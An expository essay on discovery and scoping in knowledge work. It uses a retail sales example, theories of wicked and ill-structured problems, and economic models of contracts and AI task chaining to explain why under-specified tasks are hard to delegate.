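# Discovery and scoping in knowledge work, and why under-specified tasks are hard to delegate

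## What discovery and scoping are, and the claim made about them

Professional work often begins before anyone has stated the problem properly. Discovery is investigating what the problem is, what people already know about it and what matters to those who have it. Scoping is deciding what the team will do, to what standard and with what resources, and what it will leave out. Analysts, lawyers, engineers and researchers do both, often without recording either separately on their timesheets. A common claim is that this work is hard to delegate because defining the outcomes is a large part of it, so nobody can divide it into units with fully defined outcomes and pass them to a contractor or an AI system.

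Suppose a retail chain with four regions of equal size asks an analyst why sales are falling. Sales last quarter were $384 million, down 4% from $400 million a year earlier. The managing director suspects that competitors are undercutting the chain and wants to know whether to cut prices. At first, the question seems to be why customers are buying less, and a sensible brief would ask for a price comparison, a survey of lapsed customers and a recommendation on discounts.

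The analyst starts by splitting the sales figure by region. Three regions are level with a year ago, while the north has dropped from $100 million to $84 million. Price competition across the whole chain cannot explain that, so the question becomes what happened in the north, perhaps a new rival or a closed store. The analyst then splits the northern figure by product, and the question changes again. Every line is level except large appliances, which fell from $20 million to $4 million. A drop that steep looks odd, so the analyst calls the finance department. An outside supplier owns and delivers the appliances in that region. Customers are buying as many refrigerators as before, but in January finance started counting only the chain's 20% commission as sales instead of the full price.

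The right report is a page long. It restates last year's figure on the new basis, shows that sales are level and advises against a price cut. It might also warn that bonuses or loan terms tied to the sales figure should be reviewed. No brief written on the first day would have described this report, and a contractor who followed that brief exactly would have delivered an accurate price survey about a fall in demand that never happened. A looser brief ("find out why reported sales fell and tell us what to do") would have covered all the work, but it would have left the discovery to whoever took the job, and the managing director would have had no way to tell the right answer from a plausible wrong one.

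The figures are invented, but published accounts contain milder cases. The retailer Target (2025) reported that its net sales fell 0.8% in 2024, but the 2023 financial year had an extra week, and the company estimated that sales rose about 1% without it. Questions also shift outside retail. Passi and Barocas studied a corporate data science team for *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) and concluded that how a problem is stated depends as much on the data and methods as on the goals.

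Translating a contract may well take longer than the sales analysis and require rarer skill, but the client and translator can agree at the outset what a correct result would be. The client supplies the source text and specifies the target language, the deadline and the legal system in which the translation has to make sense. A few gaps may remain, such as whether the parties will sign the translation or only read it, but an experienced translator knows which questions to ask, and the client can answer them before work begins. A second translator can check the result against the source.

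### Terms

A specification is a statement of the goal, inputs, constraints and test of success that is complete enough for someone else to do the work. Every brief leaves something out, but a task is under-specified only when an omission changes what a correct result would be. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems working from incomplete instructions, sorts these omissions into four kinds. "Write the summary" lacks a goal, since it names neither reader nor length. "List top customers" lacks a constraint, because the ranking could be by revenue or number of orders. "Use the latest dataset" does not identify the input, and "send the report to the team" assumes context that a newcomer would not have. *LHAW* calls an omission benign when the systems reliably fill it in themselves.

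Those categories fit the gaps in the translator's task well but those in the retailer's badly. Pu and colleagues start from a complete instruction and delete part of it, but nobody ever had a complete instruction for the sales report. Theorists would call the retailer's problem ill-structured, meaning that its goal, permitted moves or test of success is not settled when work begins.

Delegation means giving a task to another person, firm or AI agent and accepting or rejecting what comes back. Task decomposition means splitting a piece of work into parts that people or machines can do separately and then combine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes decomposition, which produces sub-tasks, from delegation, which also passes on authority and responsibility, so that somebody has to answer for the outcome. The retailer delegated its whole enquiry. The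 analyst decomposed it by region and then by product but delegated none of the parts, and could not have chosen the second split before seeing the result of the first.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little or no help along the way. Someone chatting with an AI model can clarify a vague request in the next message. Pu and colleagues point out that clarification is more disruptive with an agent, because each question interrupts a person and holds up the work until they answer, and too many questions erode their trust.

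Verification is checking whether a finished result is acceptable. Tomašev and colleagues place mathematical proofs among the tasks that are easy to verify and open-ended research among those that need expensive human oversight. Checking takes time even when the brief is complete. *GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on professional tasks that OpenAI, its developer, says come with their full context. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of AI work that an expert would have needed 404 minutes to produce. The managing director can see whether the sales report is clear, but would have to repeat much of the search to know whether it is right, because a report blaming competitors would have looked just as finished.

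### The task model of jobs

Economists who study automation commonly use the task model, which treats a job as a list of tasks, each a unit of work that produces some output. The model assigns each task to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost. At an airport, for example, machines now print boarding passes while staff rebook passengers who have missed a connection. In a recent review of the model, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) distinguish four things a new technology can do: make workers more productive at tasks they already perform, make machines better at tasks they already perform, shift tasks from workers to machines, or create new tasks. Each has a different effect on wages and on the demand for labour.

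In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), the best-known application to AI, Eloundou and colleagues used O\*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation does. They counted a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They estimated that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

The claim about discovery matters for figures like these because, if finding the task is part of the job, a list of tasks omits it. A list for the retailer's analyst might include extracting the sales data, comparing it with last year's, drawing the charts and writing the report. Software might do each of these well, but the list leaves out deciding to ring the finance department. If discovery takes 30% of the analyst's hours, the list covers the other 70%, and software can do 80% of what is listed, then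 software can do 56% of the job if it is useless at discovery and 86% if it is perfect at it. An estimate of 80% based on the list alone could therefore be too high or too low.

Eloundou and colleagues themselves acknowledged that it was unclear how far occupations break down into tasks, and that if the breakdown misdescribes most work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, complain that such caveats are often omitted when other researchers and policymakers reuse the numbers. They also point to a replication in which the ratings from three newer models differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix cognitive with physical tasks. They take this as early evidence that task lists fail where judgement matters. The differences show that the ratings are unreliable for those jobs, but they are thin evidence that the lists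 leave tasks out, because vaguely worded tasks could produce them just as easily.

Finding out what the client needs can itself be listed as a task, as a defender of the model might point out, and some researchers already score for it. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the field, includes a rubric with four yes-or-no questions about a task's complexity, one of which covers work whose end state nobody can define precisely beforehand. A task needs three yes answers to count as complex, so one whose only difficulty is an undefined goal would count as simple. Listing discovery as a task also doesn't solve the harder problem, which is that the model lets each task go to a different worker or machine. In the retailer's case, the discovery happened during the extracting and comparing, so an analyst who had passed those steps to someone else might never have noticed that the fall was too steep to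 be real. Some economists therefore model jobs as bundles of tasks that one worker has to do together.

### Three claims

People who say that work of this kind cannot be handed over may mean any of three things:

1. Specifying the task fully is costly.
2. The specification cannot be finished before the work starts.
3. The specification cannot be separated from the person who does the work.

The claims are ordered by how much they rule out, from least to most. Claim 1 allows delegation, but with drawbacks. Claim 2 rules out handing over a fully defined job on the first day, but allows one person to investigate and another to carry out the result. Claim 3 also rules out that division of work.

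Under claim 1, the information exists in somebody's head or files, and the difficulty is writing it down. *GDPval* estimates the time an expert spends by trying an AI model first, reviewing the output and redoing the job if it falls short, as M + R + (1 − w) × H. M is the model's running time, R the review time, w the chance that the model's version beats the expert's, and H the time the expert would need alone. For GPT-5, a 2025 model with a win rate of 39%, this is roughly 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, a saving of 44 minutes. The formula has no term for writing the brief, because the professionals who built the test had already written it. A brief that took an hour would wipe out the saving. A model that won every time would save about 290 minutes, which leaves time to write a long brief, so claim 1 matters less as models improve. Evidence that a full specification takes a trivial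 share of the time the job takes, or that workers do as well with a two-line brief as with a complete one, would count directly against the claim.

Claim 2 concerns information that nobody has yet, and how strong it is depends on when the work starts. The claim is nearly true by definition if discovery counts as work, but it can be tested if "the work" means the execution that follows. *How the discovery phase works*, the British government's guidance for teams building public services, separates the two. Discovery typically lasts four to eight weeks, and the team should build nothing during it. A team told to make an interactive map of contact centres should first turn that request into a problem, such as how to help people find the nearest centre for a face-to-face appointment, and agree what to leave out. If phases like this regularly produced specifications that builders could follow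 without reopening them, claim 2 would fail for that kind of work. Under the guidance, though, a team that goes on to the next phase still has a list of ideas to test. Even an unchanged brief would not be enough to disprove the claim, since the price survey could have gone from commission to delivery without an amendment. The test also has to include whether the result solved the client's problem.

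*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) notes that most professionals file their own travel expenses, although the chore needs no special skill, because only the traveller knows the reason for each cost. This example illustrates claim 1 rather than claim 3, because the traveller knows the reason before opening the form and could write it on the receipt for an assistant to use. Claim 3 requires knowledge that the worker cannot write down or gains only by doing the work, such as the analyst's sense that a product line does not lose four-fifths of its sales in a year for ordinary reasons. Evidence against claim 3 would be a case where one person investigates, writes up the findings and leaves, and a stranger working from the document alone does as well as people who handled both stages.

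None of the three claims implies that a human has to do the work. An AI agent that traced the sales figures, queried the finance department and wrote the page would satisfy claim 3 as well as the analyst did, because it would have done the discovery and the execution together. The claims are about limits on how finely people can divide such work, not about whether a machine can do all of it.

### Delegation between people

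The argument is older than AI. In *Knowledge-Worker Productivity*, Drucker (1999) wrote that in manual work the task is always given and the only question is how best to do it, while in knowledge work the first question is "What is the task?", and only the workers can answer it. He describes nurses at a large hospital who disagreed sharply about whether their task was caring for patients or satisfying the physicians. They all agreed, however, on the chores that got in the way, such as paperwork, flowers and telephone calls from relatives. The hospital gave nearly all of these to a clerk on a fraction of a nurse's pay, and the time nurses spent at the bedside more than doubled. Drucker supplies no data beyond the anecdote, but it qualifies the claim, because a job whose purpose is in dispute can still contain parts that are easy to specify and hand over.

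A contributor to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Don't We Know More About Knowledge?* called Drucker's division between manual and knowledge work not very meaningful, since a factory worker who diagnoses a production fault is doing knowledge work too. On that view, discovery happens on the shop floor as well as in the office. Plenty of office work, such as the contract translator's, needs little of it.

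Governments face this difficulty whenever they buy research. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs US federal purchasing. According to *35.002 General* in the edition effective 13 March 2026, most research and development contracts, unlike contracts for supplies and services, pursue objectives "for which the work or methods cannot be precisely described in advance". A rewritten FAR text on research contracts drops that sentence, but requires agencies to make bidders identify the technical uncertainties and propose ways to resolve them. Under both versions, agencies still delegate the work, and they look for the bidder with the best ideas and expertise. Under the rewritten text, price matters but does not usually decide the award.

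## Theories of problems that cannot be stated in advance

The best-known argument that some work cannot be described precisely in advance came from city planning. Rittel and Webber (1973), who taught design and city planning respectively at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* against the belief that scientific methods could settle questions about poverty, schools or crime. They called the problems of social policy "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, and contrasted them with "tame" problems such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves.

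### Stating the problem and choosing the answer

Rittel and Webber argued that someone can write down everything a competent solver needs to know about a tame problem, and the solver can then work alone. Nobody can do this for a wicked problem such as poverty. A planner might begin with low income and ask what causes it. If the cause is a lack of skills, the problem includes the schools, and if it is poor health, the problem includes the hospitals. Each possible remedy raises new questions, so a planner would have to think of every remedy before listing every fact the solver will need.

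Stating a problem of this kind therefore amounts to choosing a solution. A planner who traces poverty to a lack of skills has more or less decided to train people. One person blames street crime on too few police and another on too many guns, and each explanation leads to a different policy. Whoever writes the brief has made the biggest decision before the contractor arrives. The retailer's managing director nearly did this by asking whether to cut prices.

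Rittel and Webber added that wicked problems have no stopping rule. A chess player who finds the checkmate knows the puzzle is over, but planners working on poverty can always find a further cause to look into, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. A contract can fix the number of weeks or the length of the report, but the client can't tell from either whether the contractor has dealt with the problem.

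They also rejected the usual sequence in which a team understands the problem, then gathers information, then works out a solution. They preferred an argument among the people concerned, through which both the problem and the solution would gradually become clear. If they are right, discovery cannot be cleanly separated from building, and the client has to stay involved after signing the brief. But they argued from examples, which they took from some of the most contested parts of public policy.

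Schön (1983), in *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, made a similar case about professionals in general, including engineers and doctors. He complained that professional schools treated practice as choosing the best means to a given end and ignored "problem setting", in which people work out what the decision is, what they want from it and which means they might use. Officials deciding what road to build face geographic, financial and political issues all mixed together. Once they have somehow decided, engineers may have techniques for building the road. But if it unexpectedly destroys a neighbourhood, the officials again face an uncertain situation.

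Schön accepts that specialists can take over part of the work when the brief is clear, but he denies that their techniques can produce the brief or that it will stay settled. This supports claim 2, that nobody can finish the specification before the work starts. It leaves claim 3 open, because the official who chose the road need not build it.

His main evidence from practice is the record of computer modelling. By the late 1960s analysts had built models for almost every problem anyone had described. He says, without giving figures, that these worked for inventory control and logistics but generally failed in business management, housing policy and criminal justice. His description of how practitioners hide such failures from themselves is more useful for understanding delegation. For example, they may blame "politics" when a client ignores their advice, or simplify a factory's layout on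 paper until their method fits it. A contractor with a fixed task and a fixed fee has a strong incentive to do the same, and a client who sees only the finished work may not notice.

### What instructions leave out

Michael Polanyi attributed the difficulty to the person who knows rather than to the problem. The often-quoted line "we can know more than we can tell" comes from Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension*, but an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), is more specific about instructions. It points out that a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and argues that teaching a skill does not prove that the teacher can put it into words. If the lesson succeeds only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, the pupil has discovered something that the teacher could not say.

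Some briefs also work because a capable reader fills in the gaps. Polanyi's own professional example is medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside. He also describes how the British police built up a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and notes that even a real photograph might not be enough to identify someone. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognised him only from a film of him walking.

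None of this makes diagnosis hard to delegate. Patients hand it over every day without knowing how doctors do it, and any competent doctor will do, because the whole profession shares the skill. Polanyi's argument is a reason not to give the job to a novice with a manual. To support claim 3, it would have to cover knowledge that only the person on the case has, but his examples are mostly skills that people develop over years and share with others. Naur later made an argument about programmers that comes closer to claim 3. Machines can also acquire skills that nobody has put into words, as software does when it learns to recognise faces from examples.

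Polanyi also thought that tacit knowledge explained how an enquiry begins. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he holds that no rules account for how anyone finds a good idea for starting one. He was responding to a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, in which searching for a solution seems absurd because either you already know what you are looking for or you don't and can't expect to find it. Polanyi's answer was that researchers sense the solution before they can state it. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, a short reply, argues that the puzzle dissolves without any appeal to tacit knowledge. One way to dissolve it is to separate knowing the answer from knowing the test for it. A thief at a safe does not know the combination but knows that the right one will open the door. This works for problems that come with a test, but Rittel and Webber thought planners lacked one.

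### Simon's architect

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, published an opposing view in the same year as Rittel and Webber's paper. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) concludes that such problems do not need a special kind of thinking. Simon first lists what a fully well structured problem would require. The solver would need a definite test for any proposed solution, a mechanical way to apply it, and a way to represent every possible state, move and relevant piece of knowledge. The solver would also need to predict each move's real-world effects accurately, and all of this would have to take a practicable amount of computation.

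Almost no problem meets Simon's criteria for being well structured. Even chess fails over a whole game, because the player has to keep redefining the problem as the opponent replies. Simon concludes that the problems people face in the world start out ill structured and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver. He and Rittel and Webber largely agree up to this point, but they differ over what the preparation involves. Simon's example is an architect designing a house.

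In Simon's example of an architect designing a house, the client mentions the size of the family or the number of rooms, and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. The goals are still quite incomplete after further conversation, and the more distinguished the architect, the less the client is expected to supply. There is no test yet for a good design, and nobody could list all the structures and materials the architect might consider, though Simon's examples include camel hides and ice. He adds that the problem is no longer ill structured in this way if the architect uses a standard design.

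The task "design a house" then reminds the architect that someone has to settle the plot, the style, the number of storeys and the type of frame. The architect divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. On reaching the heating system, the architect recalls or looks up the requirement that it keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and the rate at which the proposed walls lose heat. By then the architect is working on a small, well defined problem whose solution can be tested. Simon calls such work well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

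Simon acknowledges that the parts do not fit together neatly. Later decisions undo earlier ones, and the finished house may violate a requirement that the architect met early on and then forgot. The order of work also affects the result, so an architect who designs the façade first will end up with a different house from one who starts with the floor plan.

Simon concedes almost all of claim 2. He holds that the requirements come up during the work, and he sees little point in a client gathering them all in a brief beforehand, because the architect would still have to find the right one at the right moment.

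Claim 3 is weaker. To show that his account is realistic, Simon quotes a 1923 description by Sir Oswyn Murray of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and his assistant set the speed, armour and guns in general terms. The Director of Naval Construction drew up alternative schemes, and specialists in engines, gunnery, torpedoes, signals and navigation then joined one after another, about fourteen departments in all. If Murray's description is accurate, the knowledge that the architect held alone can be spread across an organisation, so one person does not have to hold the specification.

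Two details in Murray's description limit what it proves. The constructor and his officers needed a good general knowledge of everyone else's subject, which they could get only through close relations with the specialists. And when the drawings were nearly complete, the departments found that their requirements overlapped and had to meet to agree on compromises. The specialists contributed throughout, and nobody worked from a document alone. In Simon's account no individual is indispensable, but the group still has to keep talking. Murray's description also ends when the Board approves the design, so it doesn't show whether a shipyard could build from the drawings without coming back with questions.

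The retail analyst also had to telephone someone for information, whereas the architect remembered most of the requirements or looked them up. Simon's example of learning from outside is a robot moving about in the real world. Its internal map is bound to omit things, and it has to revise the map whenever it meets something the map didn't predict. He thought the mechanism was the same as in the architect's case, but the difference matters for delegation, because a client cannot put into a brief a fact that nobody on the project has yet learned. Simon found that the programs of his day largely lacked a very large memory from which they could retrieve information relevant to a problem. Language models now have something like this, but it doesn't contain last January's change in one retailer's accounts.

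Dorst observes in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes* that Simon's work still strongly influences the study of design methods. Schön was its most persistent critic. His 1983 chapter attacks an example from Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial*, in which the solver picks the cheapest diet that meets nutritional minimums, stays under 2,000 calories and includes rutabaga no more than once a week. Schön objects that someone has to extract such a tidy problem from a messy situation. He returned to the point in a chapter of Howard's *Varieties of Thinking* (1990), arguing that Simon takes the structure of the problem as given, whereas designers make and remake it as they work, and well-formed problems tend to appear only late.

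The objection applies to the diet example but not to the 1973 paper, where the problem changes throughout. Later research on designers, which finds that problem and solution develop together, is compatible with either author. Schön's point that design is usually a dialogue among people who see the situation differently still stands. Simon's architect retrieves requirements and never has to argue about them, and in the battleship case a Board had the authority to end any argument.

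Simon answers the claim that the real work lies in structuring the problem with an argument he had earlier made with Allen Newell. If the claim were true, a person given a series of tasks of the same kind would find only the first one a problem. He then grants that much of the effort goes into structuring. His reply also suggests that delegation gets easier when tasks repeat, because a client who commissions the same kind of study every year needs most of the discovery done only once, as long as the situation stays the same.

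### Parts that barely affect each other

Dividing the house into heating, plumbing and so on works only if the parts do not interfere with each other much. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, had already stated that condition mathematically. He calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its components are weak but not negligible compared with those inside them. In the short run each component behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior.

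His example is a perfectly insulated building in which well-insulated walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms of two cubicles each, and heat flows between cubicles in proportion to the difference in temperature. In this invented case, the coefficient is 1 per hour inside a room and 0.02 per hour through the single wall between the rooms. A temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves in about 21 minutes, while a difference between the average temperatures of the two rooms takes about 35 hours to halve. Someone looking after one room can ignore the other for an afternoon, and over a week needs to know only the other room's average temperature. If a project has this structure, a short brief and an occasional progress report are enough.

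Simon explained why such systems are common with a parable about two watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him, while Hora builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. This estimate leaves out much of the time Hora spends on the units he completes, and including it lowers the ratio to about 2,000. Because Hora's finished units stay intact when he puts them down, he could also pass them to another worker.

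Simon argues that in problem solving, a partial result that shows recognisable progress serves the same purpose as a stable unit. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each would take about fifty billion billion attempts to open by trial and error, but only about 500 if each dial clicked at the right setting. The retail analyst's regional split was a similar sign of progress, because three regions were level and one was not.

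Simon admits that near-decomposability is a strong property that very few conceivable systems have, though he thinks it is common in nature and in organisations, where departmental boundaries work like the walls. He mentions consumption as an exception. Most industries in an economy interact strongly with only a few others, but consumption is linked to nearly all of them, so economists have to treat it separately. The definition of the problem may hold a similar position in a project, because parts that are nearly independent of one another can still depend on the same assumption. The price comparison, the survey of lapsed customers and the recommendation on discounts could have gone to three contractors who never spoke to each other, but all three jobs became pointless at once when finance explained the commission.

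The choice of parts also matters. If the retailer had given each of its four regions to a different analyst, the analyst covering the north would probably have found the answer. If it had divided the work by suspected cause, with one analyst on competitors, another on store closures and a third on customer complaints, all three might have worked carefully and still missed it. Simon knew that some divisions disrupt the interactions less than others, and he considered learning to choose well part of an architect's training. But with a new problem, someone has to choose the division before knowing where the interactions are.

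Schön's 1990 chapter gives an example of a problem that cannot safely be divided. A clinician treating fluid on the lungs may use digitalis, diuretics and potassium, and each affects how the patient responds to the others, so the clinician has to plan them together. He argues that parts become independent mainly in the late stages of design, when the central features are settled and only details such as the colour of a machine's housing remain. Even then, a finishing touch sometimes forces the designers to rework the design. Schön and Simon could both be right about different projects, but neither offers a way to tell in advance which kind a project is.

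### Wicked problems outside public policy

Rittel and Webber thought that nearly every question of public policy was wicked, from the route of a freeway to a tax rate. Their paper was not about ordinary commercial work, and the retailer's case has only some of the properties they describe. As in a wicked problem, the managing director's description of the problem included a remedy, but the enquiry had a stopping rule. The analyst could stop after finding that the change in how finance recorded appliance sales accounted for every dollar of the fall. That answer was also true, whereas Rittel and Webber held that policies cannot be meaningfully correct or false.

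Other commercial questions are closer to planning. A chain deciding whether to leave the north has no figures to reconcile that would show when the analysis is complete, so its consultants will stop when the fee runs out. Rittel and Webber also pointed out that a city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily undo it. A company that has closed a factory or completed a merger is in much the same position, whereas an online shop can show a new page to some of its customers for a week and then withdraw it.

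The biggest difference between public planning and work inside a company is who can settle a disagreement. Rittel and Webber's pessimism depends heavily on pluralism, because a society of many groups has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness. In a company, a managing director can rule that profit comes before market share this year. The ruling may be foolish, but it gives the analyst a test to work to. Where nobody can enforce such a ruling, as with Drucker's nurses and their disputed task, an organisation faces something like the planner's difficulty.

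This variation is one reason later writers have attacked the category. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, complained that scholars lump these problems together as intractable, and proposed grading them by complexity and by how much the people involved disagree. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'Wickedness'*, rejected the concept outright, arguing that policy scholars already had better accounts of public problems before 1973 and that what people call wickedness is largely a matter of the political distance between those asking the questions. Simon's paper had in effect already made Alford and Head's complaint, since it denies any real boundary between well structured and ill structured problems.

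Pesch and Vermaas defend the original paper in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*. They argue that public administration scholars adopted the "wicked" label but largely ignored the planning dilemmas behind it. On their account, these dilemmas arise from how institutions are currently set up, so a better administrative framework or method will not remove them, and officials should instead treat public opposition as a chance to learn. This only partly answers Turnbull and Hoppe, since both sides trace the difficulty to relations between people. On either view, a client whose managers disagree about what they want will not resolve the disagreement by writing a longer brief or hiring a more capable contractor.

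## Economic models of splitting work and handing it over

Economists usually ask how much of a problem is worth stating, rather than whether anyone can state it in full. They also ask who decides when something comes up that the brief left out. They first developed this reasoning for contracts between firms, and several have recently adapted it to AI. Most of the models compare two costs, so it is fairly easy to see where a model includes discovery and where the modeller has assumed that somebody already did it.

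### Contracts with gaps

Oliver Williamson, who won the economics Nobel for work on the boundaries of firms, argued that gaps in a contract become expensive once one side has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship, because the other side can then reopen the terms. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of xAI, which could have built its Colossus data centre anywhere. Once it had sunk billions into a site in Memphis, the city could demand concessions, and it did. Discovery is a similar investment, because what an analyst learns about one retailer's accounts is of little use to other retailers. After a month of discovery, the client cannot cheaply replace the analyst, and the analyst cannot sell what they learned to anyone else.

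Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, and Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, assumed that contracts have gaps and asked who should decide what happens in situations a contract doesn't cover. In their theory the owner of the assets decides, a power called a residual right of control. The owner does better in later bargaining and so has more reason to invest beforehand. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose investment matters more. Garicano's essay gives the example of a building contract that sets delivery for March but doesn't cover a day when the electrician and the plumber both need the same wall. A manager with authority over both can decide who gets it.

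The usual version of these theories assumes that the two sides cannot describe an event in the contract beforehand, but can both see it and bargain over it once it happens. That fits the example of the wall but not the retailer, where finance had changed the sales figure in January and neither the managing director nor the analyst knew there was anything to discuss.

Serôdio's *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* describes employment as one answer to the same difficulty. The worker accepts a fixed wage, and the employer gains the right to decide later what the work is, so the employer can delegate a task that nobody has specified. Merchants in early industrial England lacked that right when they gave wool to spinners and weavers in their cottages and paid them by the piece. They could set a price per yard, but they could not write down how to judge the fibre, set up a new water frame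 or train a beginner, and factories replaced the system partly for that reason. Missing details in a task description are likewise a much bigger obstacle for a fixed-price contractor than for an employee with the same skills.

In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001), a buyer who wants a building chooses how complete a design to pay for. Completeness is the probability, τ, that the design will still be right once construction is under way. Raising τ costs money, and costs more for a more complex project.

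The buyer also chooses how to pay. Under a fixed price, the builder keeps any savings and so works hard to find them. But if the design turns out to be wrong, the two sides have to renegotiate, and some of the project's value is lost in haggling because the builder knows better than the buyer what the change will cost. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee, so the builder has little reason to economise but also little reason to fight over a change.

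Leaving aside the cost of the design itself, a simplified version of the choice fits on one line. Let s be what the builder's extra effort saves under a fixed price, and k the value lost in renegotiating a change. A fixed price is better when

(1 − τ) × k < s

If s is $60,000 and k is $200,000, a fixed price is better as long as the chance of a change is below 30%. For a plain warehouse, a modest fee might buy drawings with only a 10% chance of needing a change. The expected loss is then $20,000, so the buyer should fix the price. For a hospital, pushing τ above 0.5 might cost more than it is worth. The expected loss is then $100,000, so cost-plus is better. Bajari and Tadelis therefore predict detailed designs and fixed prices for simple projects, and sketchier designs and cost-plus contracts for complex ones.

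This is close to claim 1, that specifying a task fully is costly, and adds that a buyer who leaves the design incomplete may be acting sensibly. It is less useful for claim 2, because although the buyer does not know which change will be needed, they do know that they want a building, what it would be worth and roughly how likely the design is to fail. The retailer's managing director would have put τ close to 1, because a price comparison is easy to describe, and would have chosen a fixed price. Neither kind of contract protects a buyer who is badly wrong about τ.

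### Checking AI work at the last step

In the models written for AI, the contractor is nearly free to employ and fails some of the time, so the main expense is the human time spent asking and checking. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or ask an AI to do it and check the result. The firm can also give the AI several consecutive steps and check only what comes out of the last one, which they call a chain. If prompting and checking at the last step take t hours, and the AI gets the steps right with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the worker tries again until an attempt succeeds. The expected time is

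t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

One of their examples has three steps, which take 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand. The AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking its work takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units. If each step is considered separately, the human should do the first two and the AI the last, which takes 35.4 units in total. On the middle step, using the AI would take 3.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 12 units, against 6 by hand. But giving the AI all three steps and checking only the last takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The AI does the middle step despite its low success rate because giving that step to a human would mean doing or checking the first step separately, which takes at least 25 units.

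Their running example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. When the three middle steps are chained, the data scientist defines the question, checks the draft and presents the findings, but does not see the fetching or the analysis. The retail analyst's job has much the same steps, but the question changed twice during the fetching and analysis. A careful reader would have got the same clue from a draft that happened to show appliance sales in the north, but not from one about competitors' prices.

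Demirer and colleagues assume that the steps are listed beforehand and do not change, and that the worker recognises every failure. Suppose the worker wrongly accepts one bad draft in ten. If the AI does only the last step in their example, about 1% of accepted drafts will be wrong. If it does the full chain, which succeeds on about 26% of attempts, about 22% of accepted drafts will be wrong. A long chain saves checking time but makes the result depend heavily on the one remaining check. That check is weakest when nobody was sure at the start what a right answer would look like.

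The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, the AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If the two good steps are adjacent, the AI does both in a chain and the total falls from 28 units to about 24. If they alternate with the bad ones, no chain is worthwhile and the firm uses no AI. An earlier draft by Demirer and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does background research and prepares slides and examples in one block, which an AI can do in one go, whereas a tutor does the same things in between diagnosing what the student has misunderstood. Discovery, such as the retail analyst's successive breakdowns of the figures, is more like tutoring.

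Demirer and colleagues drew their evidence from 13,482 steps in a catalogue of business processes, sequenced by practitioners, and roughly 18,000 O\*NET tasks, sequenced by a language model. In both sets, the steps that people already give to AI appear in consecutive runs far more often than chance would produce. This could happen simply because neighbouring steps tend to be similar. But similar steps in different workflows were also more likely to go to AI where the neighbouring steps did, which is harder to explain without something like chaining. Among workflows with the same share of AI-suited steps, those where the steps were scattered used AI less.

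### The cost of a hand-off

Over a longer period, a firm can also choose where one worker's job ends and the next one begins. Demirer and colleagues assume that a job pays for all the skills it requires, for all the hours it lasts. For each job,

wage bill = total skill required × (hours of work + hours spent handing over)

Splitting a job saves money because the firm stops paying a specialist's rate for simple work, but each split adds a hand-off, in which one worker must explain to the next what was done, why, and what state the work is in. This trade-off can explain why professors wipe their own boards. The university could pay someone else less to do it, but the professor would have to find and brief that person in the middle of the lecture.

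How long a hand-off takes depends on where the work is split. A finished design or a signed-off specification is what Demirer and colleagues call a natural seam, where a short description is enough. If the work is split in the middle of something, the next worker has to rebuild the context. One of their examples has three tasks. The first needs a skill level of 3 and takes one hour, plus three hours to hand over. The second needs a skill level of 1 and takes two hours, plus half an hour to hand over. The last needs a skill level of 2 and takes two hours. If hand-offs took no time, three specialists would be cheapest, at a cost of 9. With hand-offs included, three specialists cost 18.5 and one person doing everything costs 30. The cheapest arrangement gives the first two tasks to one worker and the last to another, and costs 18.

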